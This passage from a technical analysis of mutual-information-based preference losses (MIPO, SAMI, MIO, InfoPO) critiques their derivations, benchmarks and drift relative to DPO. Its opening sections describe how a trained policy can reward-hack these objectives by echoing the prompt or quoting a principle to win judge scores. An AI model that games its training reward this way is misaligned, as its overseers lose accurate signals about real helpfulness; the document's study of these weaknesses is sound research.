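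This protection weakens in the version that Nam and colleagues use, which always takes the rejected response from a different prompt. Leaving a response's own prompt out of the average removes the ceiling of 9.21 nats, as the earlier calculation with a batch of 64 prompts showed. A copy of a long, unusual prompt can then have a higher estimated PMI than any answer to it. The training data would contain few such copies, because the reference model writes all the responses, but a milder form of copying is easy to learn. Chosen responses share more words with their prompts than rejected ones do, so a policy can separate most pairs by echoing the prompt.

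In one of the paper's examples, a user who likes answers that consider "dietary restrictions, cultural tastes, or health-related matters" asks why a speaker in a dialogue wants a salad. The first three headings in the MIPO-trained model's response are "Dietary Preferences", "Cultural Tastes" and "Health-Related Matters". A judge that scores how well a response addresses the user's description would probably reward this repetition, whether or not the user finds it helpful. The repetition would also increase variety as measured by Self-BLEU. The gains in mathematics and science are more reliable evidence of improvement, because repeating the question there doesn't produce a correct answer.

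SAMI's contrastive loss has the same ceiling as InfoNCE, so a policy gains little by making its responses more distinctive than necessary. But a response that quotes the principle would satisfy both terms of the loss, and neither term compares the policy with a reference model. PPO on the policy's own PMI has no ceiling, and its reward keeps changing as the policy does, which makes it the most exposed of these methods to reward hacking.

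Preference labels set the direction of RMiPO's updates, so it raises the probability of a response that copies the prompt only if annotators chose one. EPPO doesn't reward mutual information, so it doesn't encourage copying. It is still vulnerable to responses that score well on the reward model and have ordinary energy loss. The information-bottleneck penalty has the same kind of gap.

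## Do preference losses built on mutual-information bounds drift less than DPO?

The experiments on MIO and InfoPO, the two main losses of this kind, don't show whether they drift less than DPO, because neither set reports the KL divergence between the trained policy and the reference model. In these experiments, both losses reduced or reversed a side effect of DPO, in which the responses annotators preferred become less likely during training. Both also scored higher than DPO on nearly every benchmark, often by small margins.

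MIPO and SAMI increase the mutual information between a response and its prompt or a principle. The losses in this section instead use the mutual information between responses and annotators' choices. The preference data determine this quantity before training starts, so training can only improve an estimate of it.

### Which variables is the information between?

Xiao, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *InfoPO*, name their variables clearly. Y is a response, C is a label that marks it as chosen or rejected, and the information between them is conditional on the prompt, I(Y;C|X). A closely related quantity has a simple link to DPO. Put the two responses of a preference pair in random order and let C be the position of the chosen one. Without seeing the responses, the uncertainty about C is log 2. The average DPO loss can't be lower than the uncertainty that remains after seeing them, so

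I(C; both responses | prompt) ≥ log 2 − average DPO loss

Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so the loss is log 2 and the bound is zero. If 73% of annotators prefer the same response in every pair, the lowest possible loss is 0.582, at which the bound reaches 0.111 nats. The mutual information is 0.111 nats throughout training. The policy is the critic that estimates it, so lowering the loss improves the estimate without increasing the information.

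Lv and colleagues instead imagine one model, π_chosen, that writes the chosen responses and another that writes the rejected ones. They interpret RLHF and DPO as raising the mutual information between the policy and π_chosen while lowering it between the policy and the other model. *The Secret Engine Behind RLHF*, listed for ICML 2026, has nearly the same abstract.

### Testing the derivation

The derivation has four steps:

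1. Write the Donsker-Varadhan lower bound on I(π; π_chosen) with a critic T.
2. Add the rejected responses to the average of exp(T), which can only lower the bound.
3. Estimate the averages from one chosen and one rejected response, which gives log sigmoid(T(x,y_c) − T(x,y_r)). Apart from its sign, this is the loss that trains a reward model.
4. Set T to β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], which gives DPO.

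The first step lacks a suitable pair of variables. Two models that answer the same prompt independently share only the prompt, and nothing in a preference dataset pairs the policy's response with a chosen one. In their appendix, Lv and colleagues define the joint distribution over prompts and chosen responses, which doesn't involve the policy. Their later ICLR 2026 submission confirms this with a proof that the bound's gradient with respect to the policy is zero when the critic is a separate network, such as a reward model.

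The expression from the third step is never positive, and mutual information is never negative, so the expression is a lower bound on any mutual information. Adding log 2, as in the inequality above, makes the bound informative without changing its gradient.

For the fourth step, Lv and colleagues start with the critic T = log(π/π_chosen) and assume that π_chosen is proportional to π_ref exp(αr), where r is the policy's implicit reward. The critic then equals (1 − αβ) times DPO's log-ratio, plus a constant for each prompt. At α = 1/β, which makes π_chosen the usual KL-penalised optimum, this factor is zero and the critic no longer depends on the response. Using the same factor for rejected responses also requires the chosen and rejected models to be identical. These assumptions are unnecessary because the bound allows any critic. Xiao and colleagues choose β log(π/π_ref) directly and reach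 DPO through InfoNCE.

The link to the reinforcement-learning stage of RLHF is looser. The bound subtracts the logarithm of an average ratio, while a KL penalty subtracts the average of the logarithm, which is smaller. For the toy policy that gives the long response with probability 0.9, the two values are 0.495 and 0.368 nats. Because replacing the first term with the second subtracts less, the objective may no longer be a lower bound. Lv and colleagues note that the error is small when the ratio stays close to 1, so the approximation works best when the policy has changed little.

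They also conclude that RLHF can't create abilities that the base model lacks, defining an ability as a nonzero probability of the correct answer. The formula for the KL-penalised optimum already implies this, since it multiplies the reference probability. But language models give every response some probability, so by this definition they already have every ability. In the later version, they respond with a theorem that the training signal for a response outside the data shrinks at least in proportion to its probability, and attribute this to the Donsker-Varadhan estimator. The same calculation gives a bound of the same form for MIO, so changing the estimator doesn't remove the problem.

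### Why chosen responses become less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses both have a log probability of −100 under the reference model. After training, the chosen one has −110 and the rejected one −140. The gap has grown from 0 to 30 nats, and at β = 0.1 the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.049, yet the chosen response is now 22,000 times less likely. The loss would be the same if training had raised the chosen response's log probability by 10 nats and lowered the rejected one's by 20.

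Similarity between the two responses helps to explain why training takes the first route. Let g_c and g_r be the gradients of their log probabilities with respect to the network's parameters. A small DPO step changes the two log probabilities in proportion to

chosen: |g_c|² − g_c·g_r

rejected: g_c·g_r − |g_r|²

The product g_c·g_r is large when both responses depend on the parameters in similar ways, for example because they share many words. If |g_c|² is 4, |g_r|² is 9 and the product is 5, each step lowers the log-probability of the chosen response by 1 unit and that of the rejected response by 4. The gap widens by 3 units per step, even though both responses become less likely.

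*DPO-Shift* (2025) found that DPO moved the log-probability distributions of both chosen and rejected responses sharply down on test data, and named similarity between the paired responses as an important cause. The probability these responses lose moves to other responses. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this benign when those other responses are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse, such as responses with the opposite meaning. It found catastrophic shifts even when training on a single prompt with one-token responses.

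*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that DPO can minimise its loss while the policy still prefers the rejected response to the chosen one, if the reference model favours the rejected one strongly enough.

Lv et al. and Xiao et al. offer a further explanation, that the gradient for the rejected response grows extremely large as its probability approaches zero. This is true of the derivative with respect to the probability. But networks produce probabilities by exponentiating scores, so the derivative with respect to the log probability is more relevant. In DPO, the gradients with respect to the chosen and rejected log probabilities are always equal and opposite, and both shrink as the gap between those log probabilities widens.

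### MIO

MIO keeps DPO's log-ratio as the critic but replaces the Donsker-Varadhan estimator with the Jensen-Shannon one. Write a for the chosen response's log-ratio, log [π(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x)], and b for the rejected one's. The loss is

log(1 + exp(−βa)) + ½ log(1 + exp(βa)) + ½ log(1 + exp(βb))

The reference model therefore appears in all three terms. The chosen response appears twice because the estimator contrasts chosen responses with an equal mixture of chosen and rejected ones. Unlike DPO's loss, this loss has different values for the two outcomes in the earlier example.

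| Outcome at β = 0.1 | a | b | DPO loss | MIO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| Both less likely | −10 | −40 | 0.049 | 1.479 |
| Chosen more likely, rejected less likely | 10 | −20 | 0.049 | 1.033 |

Letting both responses fall by these amounts leaves the MIO loss higher than it was before training.

The derivative of the loss is β(1.5 sigmoid(βa) − 1) with respect to a and ½β sigmoid(βb) with respect to b. At the start, the loss pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down with equal strength, 0.25β. When βb has fallen to −4 and a is still zero, the push on the rejected response is only 0.009β, while the push on the chosen one is still 0.25β. Under DPO, both pushes would be 0.018β at that point. In the example with similar gradients, MIO would therefore lower the chosen response's probability at first and then start raising it.

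The push on the chosen response reverses when βa reaches log 2, which means a = 6.9 nats at β = 0.1. Lv and colleagues present this as protection against overfitting. The threshold is log 2 because a response that annotators always choose is twice as common among the chosen responses as in the mixture. If annotators label the same pair many times and 73% prefer one response, MIO's optimum raises that response by 3.8 nats and lowers the other by 6.2. DPO's optimum has the same gap of 10 nats, but MIO also determines how far each response moves.

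Lv and colleagues first compared MIO with DPO on a small network with 4 prompts and 10 possible responses. When the rejected response started out very unlikely, DPO lowered the probability of the chosen response as well as the rejected one, while MIO avoided this in all four scenarios. When they trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, the implicit reward of the chosen responses rose under MIO and fell under DPO.

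The ICLR submission reports benchmark scores for three models, averaged below over seven tests of mathematics, medical questions and reasoning. The averages exclude Hendrycks MATH, on which every method scored below 0.3%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.04% on that test before training but 49.5% on a subset of hard MATH problems, so the low scores are almost certainly due to how the answers were parsed.

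| Starting model | Before training | DPO | NCA | Best other method | MIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 26.0 | 27.2 | 26.8 | 28.7 (KTO) | 28.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 31.4 | 31.6 | 32.3 | 33.5 (SimPO) | 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 42.1 | 43.2 | 42.9 | 43.7 (SLiC) | 45.8 |

MIO's lead over DPO ranges from 1.6 to 3.3 points. On Mistral, it ranked first on five of the eight benchmarks, but its margin over the next-best method was only 0.02 to 0.14 points. With one reported score per method and no error estimates, leads this small can't establish a ranking.

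MIO's loss appears to have the same formula as NCA-Pair, which Chen and colleagues published in 2024. Lv and colleagues report that MIO raises the chosen reward and the reward gap more than NCA-Pair does, but they searched β between 5 and 10 for MIO and between 0.01 and 0.15 for NCA. If the formulas are the same, MIO's advantage must come from differences in β or other settings, not from the choice of mutual-information estimator.

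MIO's large β values constrain the model less than they appear to, because Lv and colleagues average log probabilities over tokens. If they do this for both models, the target log probability for the chosen response at β = 10 is 0.069 nats per token above the reference, or about 14 nats for a 200-token response.

### InfoPO

Xiao and colleagues replace InfoNCE with another lower bound, the NWJ estimator, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan. It averages the critic over matched pairs, subtracts the average of the critic's exponential over mismatched ones and adds 1. With log(π/π_ref) as the critic, the loss for a preference pair is

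−log π(y_c|x) + π(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x)

The first term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response. The second lowers the probability of the rejected response. The reference model remains only in the second term, because its probability for the chosen response is a constant and doesn't affect training.

The loss avoids the Bradley-Terry assumption because it never models an annotator's choice as a function of the gap between two scores. It instead assumes that rejected responses are random samples from the reference model. The link to I(Y;C|X) is also weaker than the derivation suggests, because the critic does not depend on the label C, and for any such critic the NWJ bound on I(Y;C|X) is at most zero. The estimator can instead measure KL(π_chosen || π_ref), the divergence of the chosen responses from the reference model's responses.

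InfoPO's main theorem states that minimising the loss minimises the reverse KL from the policy to the distribution of chosen responses, KL(π || π_chosen), and so concentrates the policy on high-reward responses. The theorem's own assumption undermines this. If rejected responses come from π_ref, the average of the second term is

Σ π_ref(y|x) × π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) = Σ π(y|x) = 1

This is true of every policy, so the second term has no effect on average. That leaves only supervised fine-tuning, which minimises the forward KL, KL(π_chosen || π). The forward and reverse KL are both zero when the policy equals π_chosen, and the proof relies on this, but minimising them gives different policies when the model can't match π_chosen exactly.

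The second term affects training in the experiments because the rejected responses are not random samples from the reference model. In UltraFeedback, they come from a mixture of models and tend to be worse than the chosen ones. The loss's gradient with respect to the chosen response's log probability always has magnitude 1. For the rejected response, the magnitude equals its probability ratio, π/π_ref, which starts at 1 and falls to 0.018 once the response's log probability has dropped by 4 nats. In the earlier example, InfoPO's loss rises by 9 if both responses become less likely and falls by 11 if the chosen one becomes more likely.

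Xiao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback and compared InfoPO with six other losses on seven benchmarks. InfoPO came first on five benchmarks with Mistral and on all seven with Llama. The largest differences were on GSM8K and AlpacaEval 2. CPO, in the table below, is a contrastive loss with an added fine-tuning term on the chosen response.

| Method | Mistral, GSM8K | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, AlpacaEval 2 |
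|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 21.8 | 12.5 | 38.7 | 15.5 |
| CPO | 33.1 | 8.9 | 46.9 | 8.1 |
| SimPO | 22.2 | 20.8 | 31.5 | 20.3 |
| InfoPO | 32.1 | 21.6 | 49.1 | 26.6 |

On the other five benchmarks, InfoPO led DPO by 0.2 to 1.9 points. The paper highlights a relative gain of more than 12% over the best rival in mathematics on Mistral, but the absolute scores were 2.79 for InfoPO and 2.49 for the rival.

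CPO does almost as well as InfoPO on GSM8K, so direct training on the chosen responses probably explains most of InfoPO's gain there. The same pattern appeared when the models generated their own preference pairs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 49.8 with DPO, 67.4 with CPO and 69.8 with InfoPO. The mutual-information derivation may have led to a better way of lowering the likelihood of rejected responses, since InfoPO avoids CPO's poor results on AlpacaEval 2. However, the AlpacaEval 2 figures are raw win rates, so longer answers could account for part of the difference.

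InfoPO also did better than DPO in smaller tests. With Pythia 2.8B, InfoPO's summaries beat the dataset's chosen ones in 60.1% of GPT-4 evaluations, compared with 57.6% for DPO's. For dialogue, the win rates were 64.9% for InfoPO and 59.4% for DPO.

Scores from the two papers can't be combined to rank MIO against InfoPO. For Mistral-7B trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, Lv and colleagues report 36.5 on GSM8K and Xiao and colleagues report 21.8. That gap is larger than either method's gain over DPO, and Lv and colleagues' DPO score is higher than Xiao and colleagues' InfoPO score. Different rules for extracting the final answer may explain the gap.

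*InfoPO* claims in its abstract that its method prevents the chosen response's likelihood from decreasing, but its training-curve captions describe a smaller decline than under DPO for both models. Going by the captions, which are the better guide, InfoPO reduced the decline but did not prevent it.

### Chosen-response probability is not drift

A change in the probability of chosen responses does not determine the KL divergence. If a reference model gives a chosen response a log probability of −100, a policy could make that response 22,000 times less likely, change little else, and have a KL divergence of practically zero. This is because both models would almost never produce the response. A policy that always gave the chosen response would have a KL divergence of 100 nats, although it would look ideal on a plot of chosen-response probability.

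InfoPO has no term that discourages the second policy. As the rejected response becomes rare, the loss turns into the supervised fine-tuning loss, which is lowest when the policy gives the chosen response probability 1. Supervised fine-tuning caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments. InfoPO might therefore drift further than DPO, even if it overfits less by other measures.

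MIO partly constrains the policy because its loss determines the probabilities of the compared answers as well as the ratio between them. In the earlier refrigerator example, the preference data compared only the short and long answers. DPO's loss was therefore the same for two policies that gave the padded answer 5.6% and 90% of the time. At β = 1, MIO's average losses for these policies are 1.37 and 2.42. Its optimum gives the long answer a probability of 0.485 and the short one 0.453, leaving 0.061 for the padded answer.

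This works because the two answers in the data account for 99% of the reference model's probability. Two 200-token responses would account for almost none of it, so a policy could match MIO's targets for both and still give the padded answer nine times out of ten. Like DPO, MIO never samples from the policy during training, so its loss would not reflect this drift. A KL penalty computed on the policy's own responses would. A developer could add one to either loss, but would then have to generate those responses during training.
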